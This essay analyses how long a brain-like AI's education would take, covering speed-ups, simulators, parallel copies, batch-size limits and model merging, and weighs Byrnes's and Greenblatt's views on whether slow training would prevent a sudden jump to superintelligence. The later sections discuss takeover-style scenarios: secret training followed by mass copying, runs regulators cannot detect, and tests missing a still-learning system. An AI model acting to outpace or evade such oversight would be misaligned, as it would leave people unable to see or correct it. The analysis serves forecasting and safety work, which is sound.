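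Hawkins is therefore right that even a small amount of unavoidable waiting rules out a millionfold speed-up. If one per cent of a 20-year education has to happen in real time, the education takes ten weeks instead of ten and a half minutes. For it to take years, as he concludes, p has to be at least several per cent. His examples show that some skills need slow practice, but not how much of an education those skills make up. In the robot case, 20,000 to 90,000 hours correspond to a p of between 11 and 51 per cent.

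Byrnes's two weeks, on the other hand, require p to be very small. Even if everything else took no time, p could be at most 0.19 per cent, which is 14 days (336 hours) out of 20 years. The driving test he proposed for machines included 30 hours in a real car. A machine learning one skill at a time could fit only 11 such skills into 336 hours. A few months would leave much more room.

The formula assumes that the machine learns as much from an hour in a simulator as from a real one. If it learned half as much, it would need twice as many simulated hours. With p at 1 per cent and the simulator running 100 times faster than life, that would lengthen training from about five months to seven. A fast simulator can therefore make up for poor lessons by providing more of them. A lesson that no simulator can teach lengthens training much more, because it adds to p.

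The machine could also study while it waits. If it planted a crop, it could read thousands of books before the harvest. Overlapping the fast and slow parts would save at most half the total time, and very little when p is 10 per cent, because the fast part is already short.

A failed run would add to the wait. Byrnes expects developers to need only one or two full-length runs, along with many smaller experiments, and believes that GPT-3, an early large language model, needed just one. He also thinks developers could often repair a partly trained model instead of starting again. At 2.2 years each, two full runs in a row would take 4.4 years, which is within the five years he allowed in 2021 but far longer than the couple of weeks he expected in 2025.

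### Dividing the slow part among copies

Some experiences have to happen in real time but don't have to happen in order. One copy of a machine could practise in a kitchen while another practised in a garage. If k copies can share the slow part equally and combine what they learn without loss, the formula becomes

T = 20p/k + 20(1 − p)/s

If p is 10 per cent and the rest runs 100 times faster, one machine needs 2.2 years. Ten copies would need about four and a half months, and 100 copies about ten weeks. Each of the 100 copies would spend only a week of that on the slow part, so adding more copies would hardly help.

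This works only if one copy's lesson doesn't depend on another's result. A hundred apprentices can each repair a different pump, but they can't learn in a week how a repair holds up over a year. If half of the slow part has to happen in order, that half takes a year however many copies there are, and the whole education takes about 1.2 years with 100 copies. The copies must also merge what they have learned into one machine, which may be easy for some kinds of learning and hard for others.

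Hawkins and Byrnes both expect engineers to copy intelligent machines, but at different stages of learning. Hawkins imagines a school where a construction robot trains for what might be years, after which engineers transfer its learned connections to a dozen identical robots. The later robots then don't need the training, but the first robot's training takes just as long. Byrnes lists the ability to merge what separate copies learn as one advantage a machine would have over a brain. If that works during training, a hundred copies could train at the same time and have their learning combined in one machine.

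## Which experience can be speeded up or shared between copies

Engineers can fit a long education into a short time by running one stream of experience faster than real time, or by putting copies of a learner through many streams at once and combining what they learn. How much a stream can be speeded up depends on where the experience comes from, because a computer can process a cookery book in a fraction of a second but a cake still takes an hour to bake. How well the copies' learning can be combined depends on how the learner changes itself as it learns.

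### Text, video and games

Text is the fastest source of experience. DeepSeek trained its V3 model (2024) on 2,048 chips that together processed a trillion tokens every 3.7 days. That is about 3.1 million tokens a second, nearly 600,000 times as fast as a person who reads 240 words a minute. The 200 million words that a 20-year-old may have heard would take 85 seconds to process, though the model would learn much less from them than the person did.

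Video takes more computation, but developers can also process it in bulk. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 (2025), which learns to predict missing parts of a video, on over a million hours of footage, about 11 times the waking hours of a 16-year-old. Meta then trained it on only 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. Given pictures of the intermediate goals, the model could plan the arm's movements in laboratories it had never seen, and it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. This is a small version of the education Byrnes expects, with videos first and a little practice at the end, but moving a cup takes far less skill than a trade does.

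Computer games can run as fast as the hardware allows. Jiayi Weng and colleagues (2022) ran Atari games at a million frames a second on one computer with 256 processor cores. The console normally runs at 60 frames a second, so this is equivalent to about 16,700 hours of play in an hour.

AlphaStar's 13,300 years of *StarCraft II* in 44 days is Knoche's estimate, which he calculated from details in DeepMind's paper:

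1. Twelve learners trained at once. Each processed about 50,000 steps a second, where a step is one look at the game and one action.
2. Each learner used its data twice, so Knoche counts only 25,000 steps a second as new.
3. Steps were on average 0.369 seconds of game time apart. Every second of training therefore produced 12 × 25,000 × 0.369, or about 111,000 seconds of play.
4. Over 44 days, this comes to 4.2 × 10^11 seconds, or 13,300 years.

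Before this, AlphaStar had learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games, or about 18.5 years of play if each game lasted ten minutes.

Byrnes's figure of 14 days is for the January version, which DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) called preliminary when the company announced the final version in October. Each agent in the 14-day run experienced up to 200 years of play, according to DeepMind's account, quoted by bit-tech. The final version played the full game and ranked above 99.8 per cent of rated human players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The Register (2019) reports that it trained for 44 days on 384 of Google's AI processors, which would have cost an outside customer about $3.2 million, or $240 per year of play.

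AlphaStar gained experience quickly because it played many matches at once. DeepMind ran about 16,000 simultaneous matches for each learner, which together produced about 9,200 seconds of play every second. The average match therefore ran at little more than half its normal speed. StarCraft II did not require as much practice as AlphaStar had. *SCC* (2021) describes a program that beat Grandmasters and top professionals after a tenth of AlphaStar's computation.

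### From simulated robots to real ones

A physics simulator can give a robot the same kind of practice, provided that what it learns still works on a real machine. In 2018 OpenAI trained a simulated hand to turn a block in its fingers, using 6,144 processor cores to gather about 100 years of experience in 50 hours. Many details of the simulation were slightly wrong, so the researchers kept varying conditions such as the friction, the weight of the block and the lighting. A program that can control thousands of different simulated hands has a good chance of controlling a real one.

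A year later, OpenAI used about 13,000 years of simulated experience to train a similar hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. An existing program worked out which turns to make, so the hand only had to carry them out. The real hand succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts when the cube needed 15 turns, but only 20 per cent when it needed 26. The way fingers touch and slip is hard to simulate, and the hand could drop the cube on any extra turn.

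Walking skills learned in simulation transfer better to the real world. Nikita Rudin and colleagues (2021) simulated thousands of four-legged robots on a single graphics card, and within 20 minutes had trained a program to walk them over rough ground. The program also worked on the real robot. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) trained a racing drone mainly in simulation, then used a small number of real flights to correct the simulator's errors. The drone won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. However, the human pilots could carry on after a crash or a change in lighting, and the drone had not been trained for either.

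Simulation can replace most of the real practice a robot needs to learn to pick up objects. Stephen James and colleagues (2019) trained one network to grasp in simulation and another to make real camera images look simulated. The robot picked up unfamiliar objects in 70 per cent of attempts without any real practice, and in 91 per cent after 5,000 real attempts. An earlier system needed 580,000 real attempts to do about as well, so simulation replaced more than 99 per cent of the physical practice. But grasping is one of the easier skills to simulate. Cloth, liquids and sticking drawers are harder, and a physics simulator can't predict how a customer will react to bad news.

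### Simulators that learn from recordings

For situations that nobody can describe in equations, a network can learn from recordings to generate the next moment. Clark's AI newsletter *Import AI 384* describes an early example, GameNGen, a neural network that generated the game *Doom* as a person played it. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) turns a written description into a world that a user can move through. It produces 24 frames a second, and the world stays consistent for a few minutes. But the user can do little besides move around, and the model has difficulty with several characters acting at once.

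According to Knoche, Waymo adapted Genie 3 into a simulator that generates matching camera images and laser measurements, and uses it to train its driving software over billions of simulated miles. He says Tesla also trains inside a world model, learned from data from its customers' cars. Such a simulator can produce a tornado or an elephant on the road, which a fleet of real cars might never encounter. But if the recordings it learned from contain few skids on ice, the simulated car may slide in a way that looks realistic but is wrong, and the driving software will learn the error.

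A single copy of Genie 3 also runs no faster than real time, and neither did the world model in which Dreamer 4 practised. So far, learned simulators add variety more than speed, unless a company runs many of them at once.

### Robots, conversations and experiments

Companies can also run many real machines at once. Waymo's cars drove about 270 million driverless miles between early 2023 and mid-2026. If they averaged 30 miles an hour, the fleet gained roughly 300 hours of driving for every hour that passed. Generalist AI, a robotics company, reported in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of recordings of physical tasks and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, it would take about nine weeks to add as many hours as a 16-year-old has been awake, though people usually choose the movements in such recordings.

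These recordings have begun to reduce how much practice robots need for each new task. In April 2026 Generalist AI reported that, in its own tests, its GEN-1 model succeeded in 99 per cent of attempts at several simple tasks, with about one hour of robot data for each. In 2025 Physical Intelligence, a competitor, had found that a robot trained on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in some 100 homes, combined with other data, could tidy kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen, though it made mistakes. Later that year the company let its robots learn from their own attempts and from people's corrections, which more than doubled their output on some of the hardest tasks. But robots still can't do the complex, open-ended jobs that Patel had in mind.

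A single robot can gain experience only in real time, which is sometimes fast enough. Laura Smith, Ilya Kostrikov and Sergey Levine (2022) trained a four-legged robot to walk from scratch in about 20 minutes of real practice, without a simulator. In 2025 Keen Technologies, a company founded by the programmer John Carmack, demonstrated a system that learns to play on a real Atari console, using a camera pointed at the screen and motors that move the joystick. Ordinary Atari experiments pause the game while the program calculates, but the console keeps running, so every action takes effect slightly late. The 42 years of play that Agent57 needed for its slowest game could not be speeded up on such a console.

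Conversation has the same limit, since a person takes seconds or minutes to answer. But a popular chatbot has many conversations at once. ChatGPT's users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 30,000 a second, according to OpenAI's study of them. A system could quickly learn from these messages how people respond to an explanation, but it could not learn in a day how one pupil's understanding develops over a year.

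Experiments on evolution can be slower still. Richard Lenski has kept 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolving since 1988. After about 15 years and more than 30,000 generations, one population gained the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. When his team restarted evolution from frozen samples of that population, the ability reappeared mainly in descendants of later generations, which suggests that it depended on earlier mutations. More flasks would have raised the chance of seeing the ability evolve, but those earlier mutations would still have taken time to arise.

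The rates that can be calculated from these examples look like this:

| Source of experience | Hours gained per hour, all copies together | Hours gained per hour, one stream |
|---|---|---|
| Text (DeepSeek-V3) | 590,000 | 38 |
| *StarCraft II* (AlphaStar) | 111,000 | 0.6 |
| Simulated robot hand (OpenAI) | 17,500 | 3 |
| Atari games (Weng and colleagues) | 16,700 | 65 |
| Driverless taxis (Waymo) | 300 | 1 |
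| Robot recordings (Generalist AI) | 60 | 1 |

For text, one stream is one of the 15,360 passages that DeepSeek's chips processed side by side. For the hand and the Atari games, it is the work of one processor core. A single stream might run faster than the last column shows, because engineers usually care about the total and accept slow streams if they can run more of them. Even so, the largest rates in the table come mostly from parallel experience. If a brain-like AI couldn't learn from many streams at once, those rates would be little help in estimating how long its education would take.

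### Ten copies of an eight-year-old

When Byrnes published *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, he hadn't considered that copies could gather experience in parallel. One reader objected in the comments that it hardly matters how much faster than real time a single copy runs. AlphaZero trained in a few hours because hundreds or thousands of copies played at a reasonable pace, such as a twentieth of a second per turn.

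Byrnes turned the objection into a thought experiment in which engineers make ten identical copies of a model like an eight-year-old's brain. For an hour, one copy reads a book about trucks, another watches a programme about baking, a third builds a sandcastle in a virtual world, and so on. He asked whether engineers could then combine everything the ten had learned in one model, and whether that model would be as good as a single copy that had done all ten things in turn.

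Byrnes thought someone who works on machine learning would say yes, because the field has always trained models this way. He counted this as some evidence, but his post assumes that the brain's learning algorithm is very different from those used today. He guessed that a biologist would say no, because brains didn't evolve to do it. The biologist he had in mind sees the brain as so intricate that any large change to one part upsets the rest. Byrnes strongly disagrees with that picture, but he used the biologist's answer as the worst case.

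The reader replied that the biologist's answer assumes what it needs to prove. Animals can't split, merge or store exact records of what they have sensed, so they would never learn in parallel even if their algorithm allowed it. A learner should also, in general, do better with more evidence. Someone about to enter a maze full of swinging blades, for example, would rather watch many people run through it first than discover each blade alone.

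Byrnes accepted that parallel experience would be useful, but wasn't sure how much. Some things have to be learned in order, as people learn multiplication before exponentiation and both before advanced algebra. He was cautiously optimistic that 30 years of experience would take fewer than 30 years in series if the copies studied sufficiently different subjects and merged often enough, but he didn't know whether it would take 15 years, five or two.

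He expected less from copies that only talked to each other. Until the AIs know more than people do, they can learn from existing textbooks and lectures, so explanations from another copy would add little.

### How many examples a learner can use at once

Researchers can measure how much parallel experience helps today's neural networks. At each training step, a network calculates the gradient, the direction in which to change its parameters to reduce its error. A single example gives a poor estimate of the best direction because every example has quirks. Averaging over a batch of examples cancels some of them. Once the average is accurate, a larger batch barely improves the estimate.

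Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues (2018) measured where that happens in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. Their gradient noise scale compares how much the gradient varies between examples with the size of its average. In its simplest form, it is

noise scale = (total variance of the gradient between examples) / (length of the average gradient)²

This roughly predicts the critical batch size, beyond which adding examples brings rapidly diminishing returns. The trade-off between time and data is

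(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S is the number of sequential steps, and E is the total number of examples. S_min is the fewest steps needed with unlimited examples per step, and E_min is the fewest examples needed with unlimited steps. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min.

| Batch, compared with the critical size | Steps, compared with the minimum | Examples, compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
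| One tenth | 11 times | 1.1 times |
| Equal | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10 times | 1.1 times | 11 times |
| 100 times | 1.01 times | 101 times |

Large batches save time but reduce sample efficiency. The reader who questioned Byrnes cited an image-recognition network that needed 117,000 steps in ordinary training but only 3,000 when each step used every training picture. With unlimited hardware, the second method would be 39 times faster. But it went through the full set of pictures 3,000 times, compared with about 300 times in ordinary training.

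The useful batch is generally larger for harder tasks. McCandlish and colleagues report that its size ranges from tens of thousands of pictures for a standard image collection to millions of observations for the strategy game *Dota 2*. For most of DeepSeek-V3's training, each step averaged over a batch of about 63 million tokens, or some 47 million words, which is more than a person from a home with little talk hears by age 20. The entire training took only about 240,000 steps.

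The formula makes Byrnes's question more precise. Suppose a brain-like learner needs 30 years alone, the copies merge every hour, and an hour of one copy's life counts as one example. If the critical number of copies were nine, ten copies would need 5.7 years, or 57 years of experience in total, and an unlimited number would still need three years. Learning in two years would require a critical number of at least 14. Nobody knows the critical number for a brain, and it could be below one or in the millions.

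How much extra copies help may also change as the learner develops. William Merrill and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, found that the critical batch size of language models was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off. By starting with small batches and enlarging them, they trained a model to a slightly better result in 43 per cent fewer steps. If a brain-like AI developed in the same way, extra copies would help least in its infancy and more by the time it resembled an eight-year-old.

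### When the next question depends on the last answer

The noise formula assumes that the examples are there for the taking. A learner that chooses its examples has a further reason to work in order, as the gardener looking for the temperature at which seedlings die can show. Working alone, she needs ten tests in series, each at the middle of the remaining range. If she tests several evenly spaced temperatures at once, k tests divide the range by k + 1. At one week per round, finding the cut-off to within a thousandth takes:

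| Seedlings per round | Weeks | Seedlings used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 999 | 1 | 999 |

Almost a thousand helpers make her only ten times faster, and using them loses nearly all the data she had saved by choosing well. If experience makes people efficient learners because each question builds on the last answer, then a machine that gets its efficiency in the same way will gain much less from copies than AlphaStar did. Its copies could still investigate different questions, as long as those questions are independent.

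### Putting the copies back together

The thought experiment also requires merging the copies after they have learned separate things. In ordinary training, the chips combine their results at every step, so the copies stay identical. DiLoCo, a method developed by Arthur Douillard and colleagues (2023), lets the copies diverge. Eight copies of a language model each trained for 500 steps before the researchers combined their changes and started the next round. The resulting model was as good as one trained by combining changes at every step. The method also worked when the copies read different kinds of text, which is close to Byrnes's suggestion of merging and splitting often. A follow-up by Zachary Charles and colleagues (2025) found that DiLoCo worked better with larger models.

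Merging is harder after the copies have become specialists. Prateek Yadav and colleagues tested this in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* by averaging the parameters of up to eight specialised models that had all started from the same trained model. The merged models often did better than expected on new kinds of task but tended to lose some of each specialist's skill. They lost less when the starting model was large and already capable. Ten copies of one child's brain would also start with identical connections, and an eight-year-old would be a better candidate than a newborn because the copies would start out more capable.

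Engineers can keep the specialists' parameters separate within one model instead of averaging them. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, separate groups train modules on their own data, and the combined model learns to send each piece of text to suitable modules. This preserves more of what each module has learned than averaging does, but every added module makes the model larger.

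Another solution is to teach one model what all the specialists know. DeepSeek-V4's developers trained specialists in separate fields, then had a single model write its own answers and showed it how the specialists would have continued them. Xiaomi's developers used a similar method for an earlier MiMo model. As of 2026, then, copies can learn different skills at the same time and pass them to one model. But passing them on requires more training, which takes time and computation that a simple merge would not.

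New learning can also damage what a model already knew, as happened when McClelland's network learned about penguins. Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) taught a language model new facts and then retested it on old questions. After ordinary training, its score fell by 89 per cent. When they changed only the few memory entries most relevant to the new facts, the score fell by 11 per cent, and the model learned the new facts equally well. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) had a model practise on its own answers, guided by a version of itself that was given worked examples. It learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. Both methods keep changes small or local, which should also make it easier to combine what separate copies learn, though neither study tested that.

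### What a brain's way of learning leaves open

Another reader of Byrnes's post remarked that nobody knows how the brain learns so quickly at "batch size 1", from one moment at a time. This can support either side. Perhaps the brain can work out fairly exactly what to change from each moment, because it has good priors or a better way of assigning credit. Averaging ten similar moments would then add little, and the critical number of copies would be small. Or perhaps the brain learns from single moments only because an animal has no others to average, and it would learn faster if it could average several.

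With the baking and the trucks, the copies need to store ten different things without disturbing each other, rather than average ten views of one thing. How easily they can do this may vary between parts of the brain. If the hippocampus stores each event separately, engineers might combine the copies' events almost as easily as files, then replay them all to a single cortex. That would preserve the memories, but the cortex would still have to learn from them slowly, one replay at a time, unless it could also use them in batches.

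Sharing may be easier for Monty, the system that learns objects by moving a sensor over them, because it stores a separate map for each object. One copy that had mapped mugs and another that had mapped tools could in principle pool their maps without averaging anything. A skill such as steering a lorry is harder to divide into separate parts, and so is a child's general sense of how people behave, which draws on everything the child has learned so far.

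## Whether a long training run would prevent a sudden jump

If a brain-like AI has to learn some things slowly, and copies can't share the work, its training could take years. That would delay the result, but it could still arrive suddenly. A company might train one system in secret for five years, then surprise the world by copying it onto a million chips in a day. If another company trained a new version every two weeks but spent ten years improving its methods in public, people would see the result coming.

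When one run takes a system all the way from unimpressive to far beyond human ability, the transition lasts

transition time = q × T

where T is the length of the run and q is the share of it that the transition takes up. If T is two weeks, the change is sudden whatever q is. If T is five years, the transition takes six months or less only if q is at most 10 per cent.

### Why Byrnes expects a jump

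Byrnes thinks it would take little research to get a new kind of AI from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent, meaning that it works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. *Foom & Doom 1* estimates perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. He says the same progress takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models keep improving. He guesses that the change would take between zero and two years for the new kind of AI. At the low end, a single training run could take it from one stage to the other within a week.

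The stretch starts only when a new kind of AI does something language models can't, because they can already do so much that it will get little attention before then. Byrnes expects most of the work to come before that point. A brain-like AI would have to build up its ability as AlphaZero did, without the shortcut of imitation that language models use. Byrnes says it was hard to get AlphaZero to the level of a skilled player, but that making it far better took very little extra work. Developers of a brain-like AI could also give it more neurons, run it faster and make it more curious. If they got stuck, they could turn to some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which would be much easier to use once somebody understood in outline how the brain works.

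His example of learning that goes beyond imitation is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created without a grammatical language to copy. But the language took years to develop, as new children joined those who already signed, so it supports the claim that such learning has no natural limit more than the claim that it is fast.

Byrnes also challenges anyone who expects gradual progress to name an ingredient that is slow to supply. An AI without it must still be able to do impressive things, but must fall short of superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. If more neurons or more speed would bring easy gains, the missing ingredient must be something else, and Byrnes can't think what it would be.

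The need for real-time experience might prevent a sudden jump. A machine might quickly become impressive at mathematics and programming, then need years to learn how a chip factory goes wrong. But a machine that had never seen a factory could still be superintelligent in Byrnes's sense, so a lack of experience would have to limit its general ability to learn and plan. It might, because people learn to judge year-long projects partly by seeing how a few turn out. Without any such experience, however, GPT-6 Astra explored unfamiliar puzzle games about as efficiently as people do, though players see results in those games within seconds.

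To prevent a sudden jump, the ingredient would also have to be slow every time. Engineers could record everything the first machine sensed during its ten years and train an improved design on the recordings in days. The new design would learn less well than it would from its own experience, as people in the antenna experiments did when somebody else chose their examples, but it would rarely have to repeat the ten years. Real-time experience is therefore more likely to slow the first machine's progress to human ability than to slow later improvements, unless those improvements need experiments that nobody has done.

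### The case for weaker and costlier versions first

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, answers Byrnes's challenge in a comment under *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks improving efficiency is the slow part. An early version of the new AI might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, although it would already beat people at some tasks. Reducing that to the brain's level would take a while, and in the meantime progress would depend on how quickly companies could add chips.

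Another comment there estimates that a human lifetime takes perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations, which cost about $200,000 in 2025. A training run that needed a thousand times as many would cost $200 million. A large company could afford that, so it would have a powerful system well before a small team could build one.

Closing a thousandfold gap took years in the one case with good measurements. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes three estimates that the computation needed to train a language model to a given result halves every six to eight months. A factor of 1,000 is about ten halvings, or 5 to 6.6 years. Byrnes objects that this progress came from features of language models that a brain-like AI would not share, particularly their dependence on data and computing power. That is a good reason to doubt that the estimate applies to brain-like AI, but it doesn't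 show that the first version of a new algorithm would be efficient.

In 2021, Byrnes allowed more time for this work. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, he noted that deep learning took about seven years to go from its 2012 breakthrough to networks with a billion parameters, and suggested that a brain-like algorithm would take three to six years to go from rough research code to polished software. This fits his later estimate of zero to two years only if most of the polishing happens while the AI still seems irrelevant, as he now expects.

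Greenblatt's second argument is that developers could get useful systems earlier by combining the new AI with language models or training it partly by imitation. Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. In his example, when Alice hears Bob say something odd, she asks what he means, but a language model trained on his words becomes more likely to say the same thing in the same situation. He thinks that giving Alice this reflex would hinder her understanding. Greenblatt replies that people do learn by imitating each other, and that developers need only find some way to use the enormous record of human behaviour.

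Byrnes adds that a mixture no better than language models wouldn't contradict him, because his two years start only when the new AI does something language models can't. He compares language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. Greenblatt points out that, if the comparison holds, language models will do a large share of human work before the new AI overtakes them. The new AI could still overtake them quickly, but the world would already have changed a great deal.

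A further objection is that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful. One reader suggests that the brain's algorithm might therefore combine some 20 innovations, and that an AI with only a few of them might be extremely expensive to run or only as capable as an unskilled worker. Another replies that inventors also developed the steam engine step by step, yet someone who copies a finished engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Whether AI would improve suddenly depends largely on the order in which researchers discover the innovations, which nobody can know in advance.

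### How fast a machine passes through the human range

Byrnes's AlphaZero example can support either side. Greenblatt points out that programs took many years to go from ordinary to superhuman play in both chess and Go. But a single training run can do it in about a day. He reads a published graph as showing that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, took from hour 15 to hour 40 of its training to rise from about the level of the world's 1,000th best player to somewhat above the best.

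Greenblatt turns this into a rate, the number of standard deviations of human skill that a program gains from ten times as much computation:

1. If Go has 100,000 serious players, the 1,000th best is about 2.3 standard deviations above the average and the best about 4.3, so the program gained 1.9. With a million players, it gained 1.7.
2. Going from hour 15 to hour 40 multiplied its computation by 2.7.
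3. At that pace, ten times as much computation would bring 3.9 to 4.5 standard deviations.

He lowers this to between 2 and 4, because the graph of a single run can exaggerate the speed of progress, and a larger version of the program seems to have needed more computation to reach the same levels. He then estimates that going from a skilled player, 2 standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman one, at 7.5, would take 30 to 300 times as much computation. The formula is

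increase in computation = 10^(5.5 / rate)

It gives a factor of 24 to 560, so his range is slightly too narrow but about the right size.

For AI in general he expects slower gains. His 2025 Redwood Research essay, *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute yields a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations, with a very wide margin of error. The estimate is based partly on how much better GPT-4 did than GPT-3.5 in exams designed for people. The essay also estimates that AI companies' effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, through more computation and better methods together.

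| Standard deviations gained from ten times the computation | Increase needed, skilled to strongly superhuman | Time at 15 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Go, upper estimate) | 24 times | 1.2 years |
| 2 (Go, lower estimate) | 560 times | 2.3 years |
| 1.2 (AI in general) | 38,000 times | 3.9 years |

These times apply only if the first skilled system already uses nearly all the chips its developers can get. Byrnes imagines a run on about ten powerful chips. Thirty to 300 times as many would be 300 to 3,000 chips, and DeepSeek had 2,048 for its V3 model in 2024. In Byrnes's scenario, a company could pass through the human range as soon as it rented the hardware. The Go figures therefore don't show which man is right, because they disagree mainly about how much computation the first capable version will need.

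Greenblatt's alternative is still fast by ordinary standards. He expects roughly a millionfold gain in the first year after AI systems take over AI research. At that rate, even the gain in the last row of the table would take only about nine months. But he gives only about a 3 per cent chance to something close to the basement scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 powerful chips takes its AI from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI.

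### What slow training would change

AlphaGo Zero spent 25 of its first 40 hours, or 63 per cent, getting from the level of the 1,000th best player to above the best. If a brain-like AI followed the same pattern, that stage would last nine days in a two-week run and more than three years in a five-year run. One Go program is a poor guide to q for a brain-like AI, but it shows that a system can pass through the human range gradually during training, in which case slower training would make the change visible.

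Developers could save a copy of the system every month during a five-year run and test all 60 copies. Byrnes warns that tests would miss a lot, because a system that keeps learning may fail a test today and work out the answer later. If the system learned slowly, testers would at least have more time before that happened.

The company would also have more reason to release early versions. Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive before anyone sells the new AI, partly because cheap training puts developers under little pressure to earn money, and partly because engineers' time would be better spent on quick improvements. Neither reason would apply to a company paying for robots and staff over five years. It might well sell an early version in the third year, which would give the public some warning.

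Slow training would also allow fewer attempts. In ten years, a developer could complete 260 two-week runs one after another, but only two five-year runs. The developer could do several five-year runs at once with different settings, but none could benefit from the others' final results. If a fault such as a loss of interest in exploring appeared only in the fourth year, the developer might have to go back to a saved copy and repeat years of training.

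Byrnes's expectation that one or two full runs would be enough relies on smaller experiments, like those GPT-3's developers used to choose its settings. Such experiments support his view that training would be short, but they may weaken his view that the result would be a surprise. Experiments that predict the full run well should give the developers some warning of the result, while experiments that predict it badly may leave them needing more than one or two attempts. Byrnes could answer that a small experiment can show that the settings work without showing what the finished system will be able to do.

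Rivals and regulators would also gain time. Byrnes thinks deliberate caution could stretch the transition by months at best, because the leading group would have to keep its algorithm secret and then give up some of its lead. A delay from real-time learning wouldn't depend on anyone's restraint, since every rival that started from scratch would face it too. Regulators would struggle to find a run on ten chips, but years of work with robots and people would be hard to hide. However, a rival that stole a partly trained copy would skip the years already spent training it.

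### What it would leave unchanged

Once the first system is trained, each copy needs only storage and a chip to run on, however long the training took. In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt guesses that when AI systems take over AI research, one company could run 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, equivalent to a million researchers. He gets the 50 by multiplying factors of three for working without rest, five for faster thinking, two for better coordination and two for flexible use of computing power, then rounding down from 60. Byrnes, who expects each copy to need far less hardware, thinks the world's chips could run hundreds of millions of copies at human level and speed. A long training run could make the jump larger, because companies would keep building chips during it and could then run more copies.

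The copies could then pass on what they newly learn, to the extent that merging works. Developers can often repair a partly trained system, so a better algorithm discovered in the fourth year might speed up the rest of the run instead of making developers restart it.

### When a time limit would rule out a jump

A limit on training speed would rule out a sudden jump only if all of these conditions held:

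1. The general ability to learn and plan depends on slow experience, and not only knowledge of particular trades.
2. Simulation, recordings and parallel copies can't replace most of that experience.
3. The system improves over a large part of the run, so that q × T is well over a few months.
4. People outside the company see or use the earlier versions, so the finished system doesn't take them by surprise.
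5. Progress beyond human ability also needs slow experience, so that faster chips and better software can't supply it within months.

If only the first two held, the limit would postpone the jump without preventing it. One system might take ten years to train, and a million copies of it might then be running within a week. If the first failed, a machine could become superintelligent in Byrnes's sense within weeks but still take years to master trades that it can practise only in real time. It would then affect software long before it affected factories.

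There might be no sudden jump even if training were fast. If Greenblatt is right that weak and expensive versions come first, a company that could train a new model every fortnight would still improve it in steps that other people could see.
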